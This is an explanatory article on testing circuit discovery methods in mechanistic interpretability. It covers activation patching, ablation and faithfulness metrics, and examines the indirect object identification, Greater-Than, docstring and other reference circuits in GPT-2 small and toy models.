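# Testing Circuit Discovery Methods on Toy Tasks and Models with Known Circuits

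## What circuit discovery does and why it needs test cases

Circuit discovery tries to find the part of a neural network that produces a particular behaviour. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks. The network is usually a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, and the behaviour is usually narrow. A common example is completing the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The result is called a circuit, a small set of internal components and connections between them that supposedly produces the behaviour.

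*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous cognition among the field's goals. A method that identified the wrong part of a network without any sign of error would do harm in such monitoring, so researchers first test their methods on cases where they have some idea of the right answer.

### A transformer as a graph

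A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector called its embedding. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described what happens next in terms that circuit researchers still use. Each token position has a running vector, the residual stream, which starts as the embedding. Attention layers alternate with MLP layers (an MLP, or multi-layer perceptron, is a plain feed-forward network that works on one position at a time). Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back to it. A final matrix converts the stream into a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means that the token is more likely to come next.

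An attention layer has several attention heads that run in parallel, and each adds its output to the residual stream. Heads are the components that move information between positions. For example, a head at the final "to" can move information there from "Mary".

Any earlier component can feed any later one because the residual stream is a sum. The vector that reaches layer 9 is the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers. A head in layer 9 can therefore read what a head in layer 2 added, unless a layer in between has cancelled it. Elhage and colleagues measure the strength of the direct link between two layers with "virtual weights", the product of the earlier layer's output weights and the later layer's input weights.

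One can draw the model as a graph whose nodes are the attention heads, the MLPs, the input embedding and the output logits. An edge connects one node's output to another node's input. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) reports 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that the field has studied more than any other. The model has only 144 heads and 12 MLPs, but each head has three separate inputs: queries and keys, which determine the positions it draws on, and values, which determine what it carries over. The total includes an edge from every earlier node to each of these inputs, to each MLP and to the logits.

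A circuit is a subgraph of this graph. Researchers agree less on what makes a subgraph *the* circuit for a behaviour. Hanna and colleagues ask for the minimal subgraph that behaves like the whole model on the task. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, observe that researchers typically claim only to have found a subgraph that suffices, not the smallest one. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, ask only for a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the model's performance, and accept that the result will depend on the method. The looser definitions are closer to what researchers do in practice. Researchers also choose what counts as a node, which can be a whole layer, a head, a head at one token position, or a single neuron.

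### Patching one activation

Suppose a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", and we want to know which components carry the identity of the landmark. The standard tool is activation patching. An activation is the output that a component has on a particular prompt, and patching swaps in the one it has on a different prompt. In the version that Heimersheim and Nanda walk through, it goes like this:

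1. Run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save the activations.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but at one MLP layer overwrite the activation with the saved Louvre one. Everything after that layer computes as normal.
3. Compare the logits for "Rome" and "Paris" with what they were before the swap.
4. Repeat for every other component of interest.

If "Paris" becomes more likely relative to "Rome", the patched layer carries information about which landmark the sentence mentions. If the output doesn't change, either the layer isn't involved or another part of the model is compensating for the patch.

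"The Louvre is in" is the counterfactual prompt, an altered version of the original that removes or reverses the information the task depends on. The choice of counterfactual determines which components the experiment can detect. Both prompts are in English and both call for a location, so a component that only processes English, or only registers that a place should come next, shows no effect. Patching from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" instead finds the components that track the language.

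Patching a node changes what every later component receives, while patching a single edge sends the swapped value to only one component and leaves the rest with the original. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, recommend distinguishing the two because a node patch disturbs many more pathways and can have side effects that an edge patch avoids.

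The direction of patching also matters. Putting a counterfactual activation into a normal run ("noising") shows whether a component is necessary, while putting a normal activation into a counterfactual run ("denoising") shows whether it is sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda show that the two can give different results. If a component C needs both A and B, noising A alone breaks the behaviour, but denoising A alone restores nothing because B still has the wrong value. If C needs only one of them, noising A alone has no effect because B is still intact, but denoising A restores the behaviour. Real models contain this second arrangement. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) reports that when the heads that normally supply the name in the Mary-and-John sentence were disabled, other heads took over. A search that noises one component at a time can miss this kind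 of redundancy.

### Removing everything else

Patching finds candidate components. To test a whole circuit, researchers leave it intact, ablate everything outside it, and check whether the model still shows the behaviour. Ablating a component means removing its information by replacing its activation, and three kinds of replacement are common.

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros. This is simple, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may depend on that output's average as a constant offset. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results.

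Mean ablation replaces a component's activation with its average over a set of prompts. This removes information that varies across the set and keeps what is constant, so the choice of set matters. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names. If they had averaged over the original sentences, the activations would still have encoded that one name appears twice, which is most of what the model needs to solve the task.

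Resampling ablation replaces an activation with the one from another prompt, usually the counterfactual one. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, preferred it, citing an argument that zeros and averages both push the model too far from activations it could actually have. Although each swapped value is a real activation, the components inside the circuit still compute on an artificial mixture of inputs, partly from one prompt and partly from another. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, call this "context distortion", and it affects all three kinds of ablation.

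The last step is to measure how much of the behaviour is left. Logit difference is the model's logit for the right answer minus its logit for a chosen wrong answer, so it has the advantage of ignoring components that raise both logits equally. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution over the whole vocabulary is from another. It is zero only when the two are identical, so it registers any change, including changes that have nothing to do with the task.

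Faithfulness is how closely the circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour when everything outside it is ablated. A common way of turning it into a number, which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, adopt for their benchmark of interpretability methods, is

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is the metric, usually the average logit difference. N is the full network, C is the circuit with everything else ablated, and ∅ is the network with every component ablated. A value of 0 means the circuit scores the same on the metric as the fully ablated network, and 1 means it matches the full network.

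Wang and colleagues measured an average logit difference of 3.56 for GPT-2 small on their sentences, which makes the right name roughly 35 times as probable as the wrong one. Their circuit's logit difference was 0.46 lower, at 3.10. If the fully ablated model gives the two names equal logits on average, m(∅) is 0 and f = 3.10 / 3.56, or 0.87. That agrees with the 87% they report, though they did not subtract a baseline.

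The faithfulness score f can depend heavily on the baseline, however. Suppose an ablation used sentences with the two names swapped, and the fully ablated model favoured the wrong name by 3.56. The same shortfall of 0.46 would then be measured against a range of 7.12, and f would rise to 0.94 with no improvement in the circuit. This example is hypothetical, but Miller and colleagues found in experiments that faithfulness scores are highly sensitive to details of the ablation that look minor, so a score means little unless the ablation method is reported with it.

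There is also no principled threshold for how much of a model's performance a circuit must preserve. Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits with 1–2% of the model's edges and at least 85% of its performance. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) keeps this convention, following their procedure with the same 85% cut-off on GPT-2 small and on newer models of three to four billion parameters from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families.

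### The workflow, and the step that computers do

Conmy and colleagues described researchers' manual process for finding circuits as three steps. Their running example is GPT-2 small completing "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a two-digit number above 17.

1. Choose a behaviour, a dataset of prompts that brings it out, and a metric. In the example, the metric is the probability the model puts on endings above 17 minus the probability it puts on the rest.
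2. Choose the graph, meaning how finely to divide the model into nodes.
3. Patch again and again, and prune every node and edge that turns out not to matter.

Researchers then go round again with a slightly different dataset or a finer graph, until the explanation satisfies them.

The third step was an obvious one to automate, because testing every edge of GPT-2 small just once takes more than 32,000 runs of the model. Conmy and colleagues automated it with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), which works backwards from the output and deletes an edge whenever the deletion raises the KL divergence from the full model by less than a threshold the user sets. Later methods search faster or differently, but they still speed up the same step.

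The name "automatic circuit discovery" overstates how much is automated. A person still picks the task, the counterfactual prompts, the metric and the graph. After the search, a person also has to work out what each surviving component does, because methods like ACDC don't do this, as Sharkey and colleagues point out. The search also can't be cleanly separated from the choices made before it. Conmy and colleagues found that the methods they compared were very sensitive to the counterfactual prompts, so a poor result may reflect a bad search, or a reasonable search on badly chosen prompts.

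### No answer key

If a method returns 500 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges, we can't check them against labels as we would an image classifier's predictions, because a trained language model has no labels for its edges. Training adjusts the weights until the predictions are good, without recording what each connection does. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) explains that to trust a procedure for checking circuits, we would have to see it distinguish true circuits from false ones, but nobody has the true circuits of the models that people care about.

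Researchers use three substitutes. Two provide a reference circuit to compare a method's output with, and the third doesn't use one.

**A published circuit** is one that researchers found by analysing by hand a real model trained on ordinary text, such as the circuit of 26 attention heads that Wang and colleagues described for the Mary-and-John task. Conmy and colleagues, who tested ACDC against several published circuits, warned that these probably include superfluous edges and miss important ones. A method that improved on the human analysis would therefore be scored lower for its corrections. Listing a circuit's edges also takes judgement. Conmy and colleagues count 1,041 edges in the Mary-and-John circuit, and Geng and colleagues count 963.

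A **known circuit** is one that somebody put into a model on purpose, either by computing the weights from a written program or by training the network to follow a prescribed design. Any edge that a discovery method misses or wrongly includes is therefore the method's error, rather than a mistake in a human analyst's account of the circuit. However, these models are small and artificial, so doing well on them doesn't show that a method can handle a network that learned from text.

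A faithfulness score needs no reference circuit, so it works on any model and any task. But it measures only the circuit's output, not how the full model arrives at its answer. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model with two identical sub-circuits in parallel, either of which is enough to produce the answer. A circuit that includes only one of them is perfectly faithful but leaves out half the mechanism.

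All three substitutes are still in use. In October 2026, Geng and colleagues tested faithfulness itself on four tasks with published circuits and ten models with known circuits. *CircuitKIT*, a software toolkit from July 2026, runs six separate checks on each circuit on the grounds that no single faithfulness score is robust.

The substitutes can also disagree. Hanna and colleagues compared two automated methods whose circuits both shared most of their nodes with the reference circuits, but one method's circuits were clearly more faithful than the other's. A more basic problem is that a model may have more than one correct circuit for a task. When Makou and colleagues repeated searches on the same model and task, they found circuits with different edges that carried out the same computation. If this is common, a method can score badly against a reference circuit without having made a mistake.

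## The indirect object identification circuit as a test case

The best-known published circuit is the one Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small for completing sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Mary, who receives the drink, is the indirect object, so they named the task indirect object identification (IOI). They picked it because it is ordinary English and a simple procedure solves it: find the names, discard the one that appears twice, and output the other. Their circuit carries out roughly this procedure with 26 of the model's 144 attention heads.

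### The sentences

Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates. One begins "[B] and [A] had a lot of fun at the [PLACE]", and its second sentence has B give A an object. The names come from a list of 100 English first names, and the places and objects from a hand-made list of 20 common words. Every word that fills a slot is a single token, which keeps positions aligned across sentences. Each template comes in both name orders, so the recipient may be mentioned first or second. The model receives everything up to the last "to" and has to predict the recipient's name.

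The averages for mean ablation come from three-name sentences built from the same templates, such as "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Paul gave a drink to". Wang and colleagues averaged within each template separately, so an ablated head keeps the part of its output that reflects the grammar of its position and loses the part that depends on the names. They also used individual three-name sentences as the counterfactual prompts in their patching experiments.

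### How "Mary" reaches the output

The 26 heads fall into seven classes. A label such as 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, counting both from zero.

| Class | Heads | Works at | Mainly attends to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | first "John" |
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | first "John" |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | "went" |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | final "to" | second "John" |
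| Name-mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | final "to" | "Mary" |
| Negative name-mover | 10.7, 11.10 | final "to" | "Mary" |
| Backup name-mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | final "to" | varies |

The computation starts at the second "John", where duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and record that the name has occurred before and at what position.

A second route carries the same information. Previous-token heads at "went" record that the token before it was "John", and induction heads at the second "John" use this record to find "went". In other contexts, induction heads continue repeated patterns, so after "John went", a new "John" makes them predict "went". In this circuit, their output instead points to the first "John". Wang and colleagues did not work out how later heads use this pointer.

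S-inhibition heads (the S stands for subject) carry the message to the final "to", where the model makes its prediction. They alter the queries of the name-mover heads so that these attend less to "John". Wang and colleagues separated two signals in what the S-inhibition heads write. The token signal amounts to "avoid the name John", and the position signal to "avoid the place where the first John stood". To measure them, the researchers patched in these heads' outputs from sentences with changed names or a changed name order. The results fit a simple sum:

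logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position signal + 0.99 × token signal

Each signal is 1 when intact and −1 when inverted, and the token signal is 0 when the name is random. The position signal has more than twice the effect of the token signal. When both signals were inverted, the measured logit difference fell from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model preferred "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary".

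Name-mover heads attend to "Mary", with an average attention of 0.59, and copy the name to the output. They copy other names too. When Wang and colleagues fed them a name directly, it was among their five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Negative name-mover heads also attend to "Mary" but lower its logit. Backup name-mover heads do little copying in a normal run but take over when the regular name movers are disabled.

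### Path patching

Wang and colleagues found these heads in the opposite order, starting at the output. Their tool, path patching, measures how much one head (the sender) influences a chosen later part of the model (the receiver) without going through any other head:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and on its three-name counterpart, and save the activations.
2. Run the original again. Give the sender its three-name activation, hold every other head at its original one, and let the MLPs recompute. Save the input that the receiver gets.
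3. Run the original a last time with that saved input at the receiver, let everything after it compute as normal, and measure the logit difference.

With the final residual stream as the receiver, patching three senders, the name movers, sharply lowered the logit difference. Patching two others, 10.7 and 11.10, raised it, which made them the negative heads. The search then moved back one step at a time, to the name movers' queries, the S-inhibition heads' values, and the induction heads' keys at "went". Because MLPs recompute in step 2, a "direct" link between two heads may run through several MLPs, which is one reason why turning the published circuit into a list of edges takes judgement.

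Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by accident, when they ablated all three name movers at once and the logit difference fell by only 5%. They repeated the path patching with the name movers still ablated, and kept the eight heads that had an effect above 2% and did not already belong to another class. They describe this choice as arbitrary. Unlike the other classes, this one is defined mainly by a cut-off rather than by what its heads do, and the eight are a mixed group. Four behave much like name movers, two copy both names equally, one favours the first "John", and one tracks the second.

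### Three criteria, and the test the circuit failed

Let F(C) be the average logit difference when every head outside the circuit C is mean-ablated, and let M be the full model. Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria.

Faithfulness requires |F(M) − F(C)| to be small. This gap was 0.46 for the published circuit, but only 0.1 for a smaller circuit of 13 heads, with no backup or negative heads and fewer duplicate-token and induction heads. A search that optimised faithfulness alone would therefore have chosen the smaller circuit over the published one, even though it leaves out half of the published heads.

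**Completeness** requires |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| to be small for every set K of heads in the circuit, so the circuit and the full model should perform about equally well when the same heads are removed from both. The 13-head circuit does badly on this criterion because removing the name movers leaves it with no heads to output "Mary", while the full model still has its backups.

The circuit's 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues tested only a sample. The published circuit's scores were small when they removed random subsets or one whole class of heads at a time. They then built sets greedily, adding whichever head most increased the mismatch, and found gaps of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the original logit difference. By this test the published circuit was about as incomplete as the 13-head one. The greedily built sets mix heads from several classes (one contains 2.2,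 5.5, 5.8, 9.6 and 9.9), and the researchers could not say what the circuit was missing.

**Minimality** requires every head v in the circuit to matter in some situation, meaning that for some set K of the circuit's other heads, |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| is large. All 26 heads passed, with effects of at least 1% of the original logit difference. But the test is lenient because the researcher can choose the K that gives each head the largest effect. After the other three S-inhibition heads were removed, removing 8.10 cut the logit difference from 1.01 to 0.24. Removing backup head 9.0 cut it only from 0.45 to 0.41, even after all the name movers and negative heads were removed.

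Wang and colleagues left all 12 MLPs running in all of these tests, so their circuit is strictly 26 heads plus every MLP in the model. A brief check in an appendix suggests that this omission matters. Ablating any single MLP after the first did little harm, but ablating all of the later ones together made the logit difference −1.1. Ablating only the first also reversed its sign. The paper also does not explain why the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John".

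The account did lead to a successful prediction. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating the other name as well should make it err more often. Wang and colleagues inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day" between the two clauses, and GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When they inserted an extra mention of "John" instead, the error rate was 0.4%. They concede that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing about the circuit.

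### Why reported accuracy ranges from 80% to 99%

Published figures for GPT-2 small on IOI look inconsistent partly because they use different scoring rules. Wang and colleagues' 99.3% is the share of 100,000 sentences in which the model gives the right name a higher logit than the wrong one, ignoring all other tokens. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, used the same rule on sentences from 15 template families and counted 884 errors in 100,000, or 99.1% correct. But Wang and colleagues also found that the model gives the right name an average probability of only 49%, with the rest spread over all other tokens.

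The 80% figure comes from Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*. They let the model write freely and counted an answer as right only if its first word exactly matched the expected name. The model scored 79.7% on 300 prompts. They call this consistent with Wang and colleagues' results, but neither metric in the original paper is exact-match accuracy.

Their prompts differ too, and one object accounts for most of the failures. The model failed on 42 of 45 prompts when the object given was "the keys", but on only 19 of the other 255, which is 92.5% correct. The same small experiment can therefore produce a figure of about 80% or 92%, depending on whether "the keys" is included. When they regenerated the prompts with other random seeds, the failure rate on "the keys" remained high, between 75% and 93%. I can only guess at the cause without the outputs, but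 "gave the keys to" may make "the" a likely next word, as in "the keys to the car". Exact matching would count that as a failure even if the model still ranked "Mary" above "John".

Moghadasi and Ghaderi say they took their eight objects from the original word lists. That is hard to reconcile with the templates, most of which read "gave a [OBJECT]" and can't take "the keys". *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026), which uses similar IOI templates, lists eight objects, including "ring", "bone" and "snack", but not "keys". The 79.7% is a fair measurement of a harder task, so it doesn't contradict the 99.3%.

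### What later work revised

The best-supported revision concerns head 10.7. Wang and colleagues had speculated that the negative heads help the model hedge its predictions. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied 10.7 on ordinary web text and found a more general job. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared, the head attends back to that word and lowers its logit. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again, and 10.7 lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. When they removed everything the head does except copy suppression, 76.9% of its effect on the output remained. So 10.7 belongs in the IOI circuit, but its role there is not specific to indirect objects. The name movers predict a word from earlier in the sentence, and 10.7 suppresses it as it would any other repeated word.

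This also explains some of the surprising resilience to ablation. Without the name movers, the negative heads have no copied "Mary" to suppress, so they stop pushing down the right answer. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the compensation to the two negative heads. Wang and colleagues had suspected dropout, a training technique that encourages redundancy by randomly disabling parts of the network. But copy suppression also appears in models trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation.

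Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, extend this idea to the backup heads. They gradually shifted the activations of name movers 9.6 and 9.9 towards their values for a sentence with the two names swapped, instead of deleting the heads. A true backup would stay inactive until the signal failed and then switch on. In seven of the ten heads in layers 10 and 11, the contribution instead rose roughly linearly as the signal weakened. They think these heads oppose the name movers all the time, and that ablation only releases this opposition.

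I would not drop the backup class on this evidence, because only four of the eight published backup heads are among the seven. Of the other four, two showed no measurable response and two are in layer 9, where the intervention cannot affect them. McDougall and colleagues also found that backup heads compensate by a different mechanism from the negative heads.

Another result is about a method that researchers tried out on this circuit. A patch can replace a component's activation along a single direction v instead of replacing all of it. If act_B is the current activation, and p_A and p_B are the positions of the two prompts' activations along v, the patched activation is

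act_B + (p_A − p_B) v

The output can change as expected even if v does not store the information in question, as Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* Suppose v is an equal mix of two perpendicular directions. The activation along the first differs by d between the prompts, but no later component reads it. The activation along the second could change the output, but it is the same on both prompts and so normally has no effect. The patch adds d/2 along both directions, and the change along the second alters the output through a route that the model was not using.

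Makelov and colleagues found a direction of this kind on IOI. It lies in an MLP layer that contributes almost nothing according to Wang and colleagues' analysis, yet patching the direction appears to change the position information about the names. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction in the residual stream that carries the same information and passed further checks. The published circuit helped identify a false positive, although the argument relies on the MLPs, which the original analysis examined least. Ahmad and colleagues note that other researchers dispute the illusion claim.

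*Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) divides the model more finely, using sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many features of which only a few are active at a time. The results largely agree with the published heads, but the model uses completely different features for the two name orders, which Wang and colleagues pooled. In "When John and Mary went to the store", the model identifies "Mary" through a feature for names that follow "and". When Mary comes first, it relies on a feature for the likely main topic. Ge and colleagues compared only one example of each order, so this difference may not hold for every template.

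### How far the circuit can serve as an answer key

A reference circuit used to score discovery methods must not omit components that belong in it, because methods are penalized for every extra component they report. Zhang and colleagues checked for omissions by testing whether the published circuit reproduces GPT-2 small's mistakes. Under mean ablation, the circuit made the same choice as the model on 99.5% of the sentences the model gets right, but on only 15.2% of those it gets wrong. It gave the correct name on the rest. Under resampling ablation, it reproduced 40.6% of the errors, but agreement on the model's right answers fell to 91.2%.

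They then searched for omitted heads that would restore the errors. Adding 63 combinations of a head and a token position raised the share of reproduced errors on new sentences from 14.2% to 75.1% and reduced agreement on right answers by only 0.4 percentage points. Random additions of similar structure reproduced at most 41.3% of the errors. Some of the added heads pass on information about the object, which the published circuit leaves out even though it can change which name is predicted. When Zhang and colleagues replaced that information with the version for "snack", the prediction changed back to the correct name on 107 of 137 recovered errors.

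The known IOI circuit is also specific to one set of weights. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-2 small with five models of the same architecture that differ from one another only in their random seed. All six models were 98.9 to 99.8% accurate on IOI. He, Wu and colleagues looked for the smallest set of heads whose activations, when swapped in from another prompt, reliably swap the answer too. GPT-2 small needed three heads, and each of the others needed two. When 95% of swaps had to succeed, some of the five seed models needed two heads and others needed three.

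In GPT-2 small, the evidence is strongest for the name movers, the S-inhibition heads and the main heads that detect the repeated name. Several kinds of experiment support their roles, so a method that misses most of them has probably made a mistake. The backup heads are a poor basis for judging a method, because the cut-off for including them is arbitrary and their function is disputed. The reference circuit can't be used to judge a method's results on MLPs, and extra heads need a separate test before they count as errors. A score against this circuit is best read as a measure of agreement with Wang and colleagues' analysis, with missed heads counting more than extra ones.

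The fame of the IOI circuit is also a problem when the discovery method is an AI agent, because the agent may already know the circuit. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* reproduces an answer in which OpenAI's language model GPT-5 describes the circuit, including its head classes and several head numbers, and cites published work on GPT-2 small.

The model's answer in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) credits the indirect object identification circuit to Anthropic, although Wang and colleagues found it at Redwood Research. This error suggests recall rather than analysis. An agent that names the right heads in GPT-2 small may be recalling them from Wang and colleagues' paper, so testing whether it can discover circuits requires one that nobody has published.

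## Greater-Than, docstring and the other small tasks, and why the same few are reused

IOI is one of a handful of tasks that papers on circuit discovery keep returning to. The set took shape in 2023, when Conmy and colleagues needed test cases for ACDC. They gathered five behaviours for which researchers already had a complete circuit, and added a sixth, induction, for which they had only parts of one. Two of the five belong to tiny compiled models, whose weights come from a written program. The remaining four tasks use models that learned from text:

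| Task | Prompt and answer | Model | Metric | Counterfactual | Edges in the reference circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | The Mary-and-John sentence → the recipient's name | GPT-2 small | Logit difference | Three unrelated names | 1,041 |
| Greater-Than | "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" → "18" or higher | GPT-2 small | Probability difference | Start year ending in 01 | 262 |
| Docstring | A Python function and its half-written documentation → the next argument name | 4 layers, attention only | Logit difference | Random argument names | 37 |
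| Induction | "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" → "ley" | 2 layers, attention only | Log-probability of the right token | Corrupted text, or zeros in place of activations | No complete reference |

### Greater-Than

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, wanted to know how a language model does mathematics. They chose GPT-2 small because path patching takes a lot of compute on larger models. GPT-2 small can do very little mathematics, so they wrote an easy task for it. Given the prompt "The [noun] lasted from the year 17YY to the year 17", the model should favour two-digit endings greater than YY. The noun is one of 120 that can have a duration, such as "war" or "pilgrimage", and the century varies from the 1100s to the 1700s.

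Hanna and colleagues left out common years such as 1700 because GPT-2's tokenizer treats each one as a single token, so in normal text the model never receives "17" followed by "00". They also dropped the first and last remaining start year of each century, so that every prompt has at least one right and one wrong ending.

Their main metric is the probability of endings above YY minus the probability of all other endings. GPT-2 small averaged 81.7% on 10,000 prompts. A model that always answered "99" would score 100%, so they added a second metric, cutoff sharpness, which is the probability of YY + 1 minus that of YY − 1. Such a model would score zero on it for nearly every start year, while GPT-2 small averaged 6.0%.

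The counterfactual prompt is the same sentence with the last two digits of the start year changed to 01. Almost any ending is later than 01, so a component that receives this prompt no longer favours endings after the real start year.

They then traced the computation back from the output, as Wang and colleagues had done for IOI. MLPs 8 to 11 and head 9.1 had the largest direct effects. MLPs can't read from earlier positions, so attention heads had to bring the start year to the end of the sentence. The researchers found seven heads, in layers 5 to 9, that attend to YY and copy it forward. When they converted these heads' outputs into scores over the vocabulary, YY scored higher than any other token.

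The MLPs do the comparison. MLPs 9 and 10 raise the scores of endings above YY, and MLP 11 raises the scores of roughly the first 50 of them. MLP 8 contributes mainly through the later MLPs. Patching its direct path to the output lowered performance by 14%, while patching its paths through the later MLPs lowered it by 39%. No single neuron compares the years, because a neuron can only scale one fixed pattern of scores up or down, and the right pattern depends on YY. The summed outputs of the ten most important of MLP 10's 3,072 neurons give a rough version of the comparison.

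To test the circuit, Hanna and colleagues fed the normal prompt through the circuit's paths and the 01 prompt through everything else. The probability difference was 72.7%, about 89% of the full model's. When they swapped the two prompts, the difference fell to −36.6%, so the circuit is necessary and largely sufficient.

They did not establish how the MLPs compare two numbers. The heads' outputs arrange the start years in numerical order. Removing the dimensions that carry this order changed little, although an MLP could apparently use it. Erasing all the information about YY that a linear method could extract from the heads' outputs only reduced the probability difference to 64.7%.

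The circuit also does less than the name "Greater-Than" suggests. It works on some related prompts, such as "The price of that [luxury good] ranges from $ 17YY to $ 17", where it recovers 88.9% of the model's performance. But the model also uses it on "The war ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17", and wrongly predicts a later year. On "17YY is smaller than 17", where the circuit would give a correct answer, the model uses other components and repeats YY. A method that recovers this circuit has therefore found how GPT-2 small continues a range of years or prices, not how it compares numbers in general.

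Greater-Than complements IOI as a test case because MLPs perform most of the computation in its circuit, and the IOI reference can't be used to judge results on MLPs. As with IOI, though, part of the edge list was chosen after the circuit was published. The published circuit includes every earlier connection to the queries of the middle-layer heads, and these would have made up more than half of its edges. Of those connections, Conmy and colleagues kept only the ones from early MLPs, which they call a compromise.

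### Docstrings and induction

The docstring task comes from work by Heimersheim and Janiak in 2023. A docstring is the documentation inside a Python function, and in one common style it describes the arguments in order:

```python
def f(self, files, obj, state, size, shape, option):
    """short summary of the function

    :param state: current status
    :param size: number of items
    :param
```

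The next word should be "shape". Heimersheim and Janiak found the task by looking for text that a four-layer model predicted much better than a three-layer one. They included the undocumented arguments "files", "obj" and "option" so that the model has to find "size" in the definition and take the argument that follows, rather than count lines or rule out names it has already used. This made the task harder, and accuracy fell from about 75% to 56%, compared with 17% for guessing.

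The circuit marks the right argument and then looks for the mark:

1. In the definition, heads 1.4 and 2.0 pass information about "size" along to the position of "shape".
2. At the last "param", head 1.4 attends to the word that followed the previous "param", which is also "size".
3. Heads 3.0 and 3.6 use the match between the two to attend to "shape", and copy it to the output.

Head 1.4 therefore does two jobs at two positions. Conmy and colleagues did not give each position its own node, because the prompts are long and the search would have been much slower. Their graph can show that head 1.4 matters, but not that it has two roles.

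The docstring reference circuit is used regularly, but it does the task worse than the full model. Heimersheim and Janiak tested a set of eight heads with all the connections between them. They also suggested which connections mattered, but had no software to test individual edges. Conmy and colleagues turned the suggestion into a circuit of 37 edges and ran it. Its average logit difference was −1.6, compared with 0.48 for the full model, so on average a wrong argument name scored higher than the right one. A circuit that did the task as well as the model would probably need edges that are counted as errors under this reference.

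Induction means continuing a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. After "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", the model should predict "ley". The model is the smallest of the four, with 16 heads and 305 edges. Earlier work had identified a previous-token head, 0.0, and two induction heads, 1.5 and 1.6. The text is the least artificial of the four, because Conmy and colleagues used 40 web passages of 300 tokens each instead of a template. They measured the model only at places where a pair of tokens occurred a second time. They had no full reference circuit, so they judged each result by its KL divergence from the full model and its number of edges.

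### Acronyms and coloured objects

Acronym prediction was one of two tasks added to the set later. *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?* (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2024) found a circuit of eight attention heads that GPT-2 uses to predict the last letter of a three-letter acronym, such as the "A" in "TLA" after "The Three Letter Acronym". According to *S³martCirc* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2027), previous-token heads and "bridge" heads pass along information about the letters, and "letter mover" heads raise the score of the right one. Heads 8.11 and 10.10 can act as either bridges or letter movers, depending on the experiment.

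This division of labour resembles the one in IOI, where previous-token heads also pass on information and name movers write the answer. A method that is good at finding token-copying heads could do well on both tasks, so success on the second adds less evidence than success on an unrelated task would.

The coloured-objects task, in which the prompt lists several objects with their colours and asks for the colour of one, raises the same issue. It comes from work by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, which Zheng and colleagues cite as evidence that models reuse components across tasks. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) grouped twelve tasks by the structure of the model's gradients, which measure how the loss responds to small changes in the weights, but neither IOI nor coloured objects joined a group. The two results are compatible because tasks can share some heads and still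 differ across the model as a whole.

### How a few tasks became the standard set

The first tasks and the first automated method came from a small group of researchers. Arthur Conmy, the lead author of the ACDC paper, also co-wrote the IOI paper. Alexandre Variengien worked on both IOI and Greater-Than, and Stefan Heimersheim on both docstrings and ACDC. A research programme at Redwood Research supported both the Greater-Than project and ACDC. Conmy and colleagues therefore knew these circuits best when they needed some to test against.

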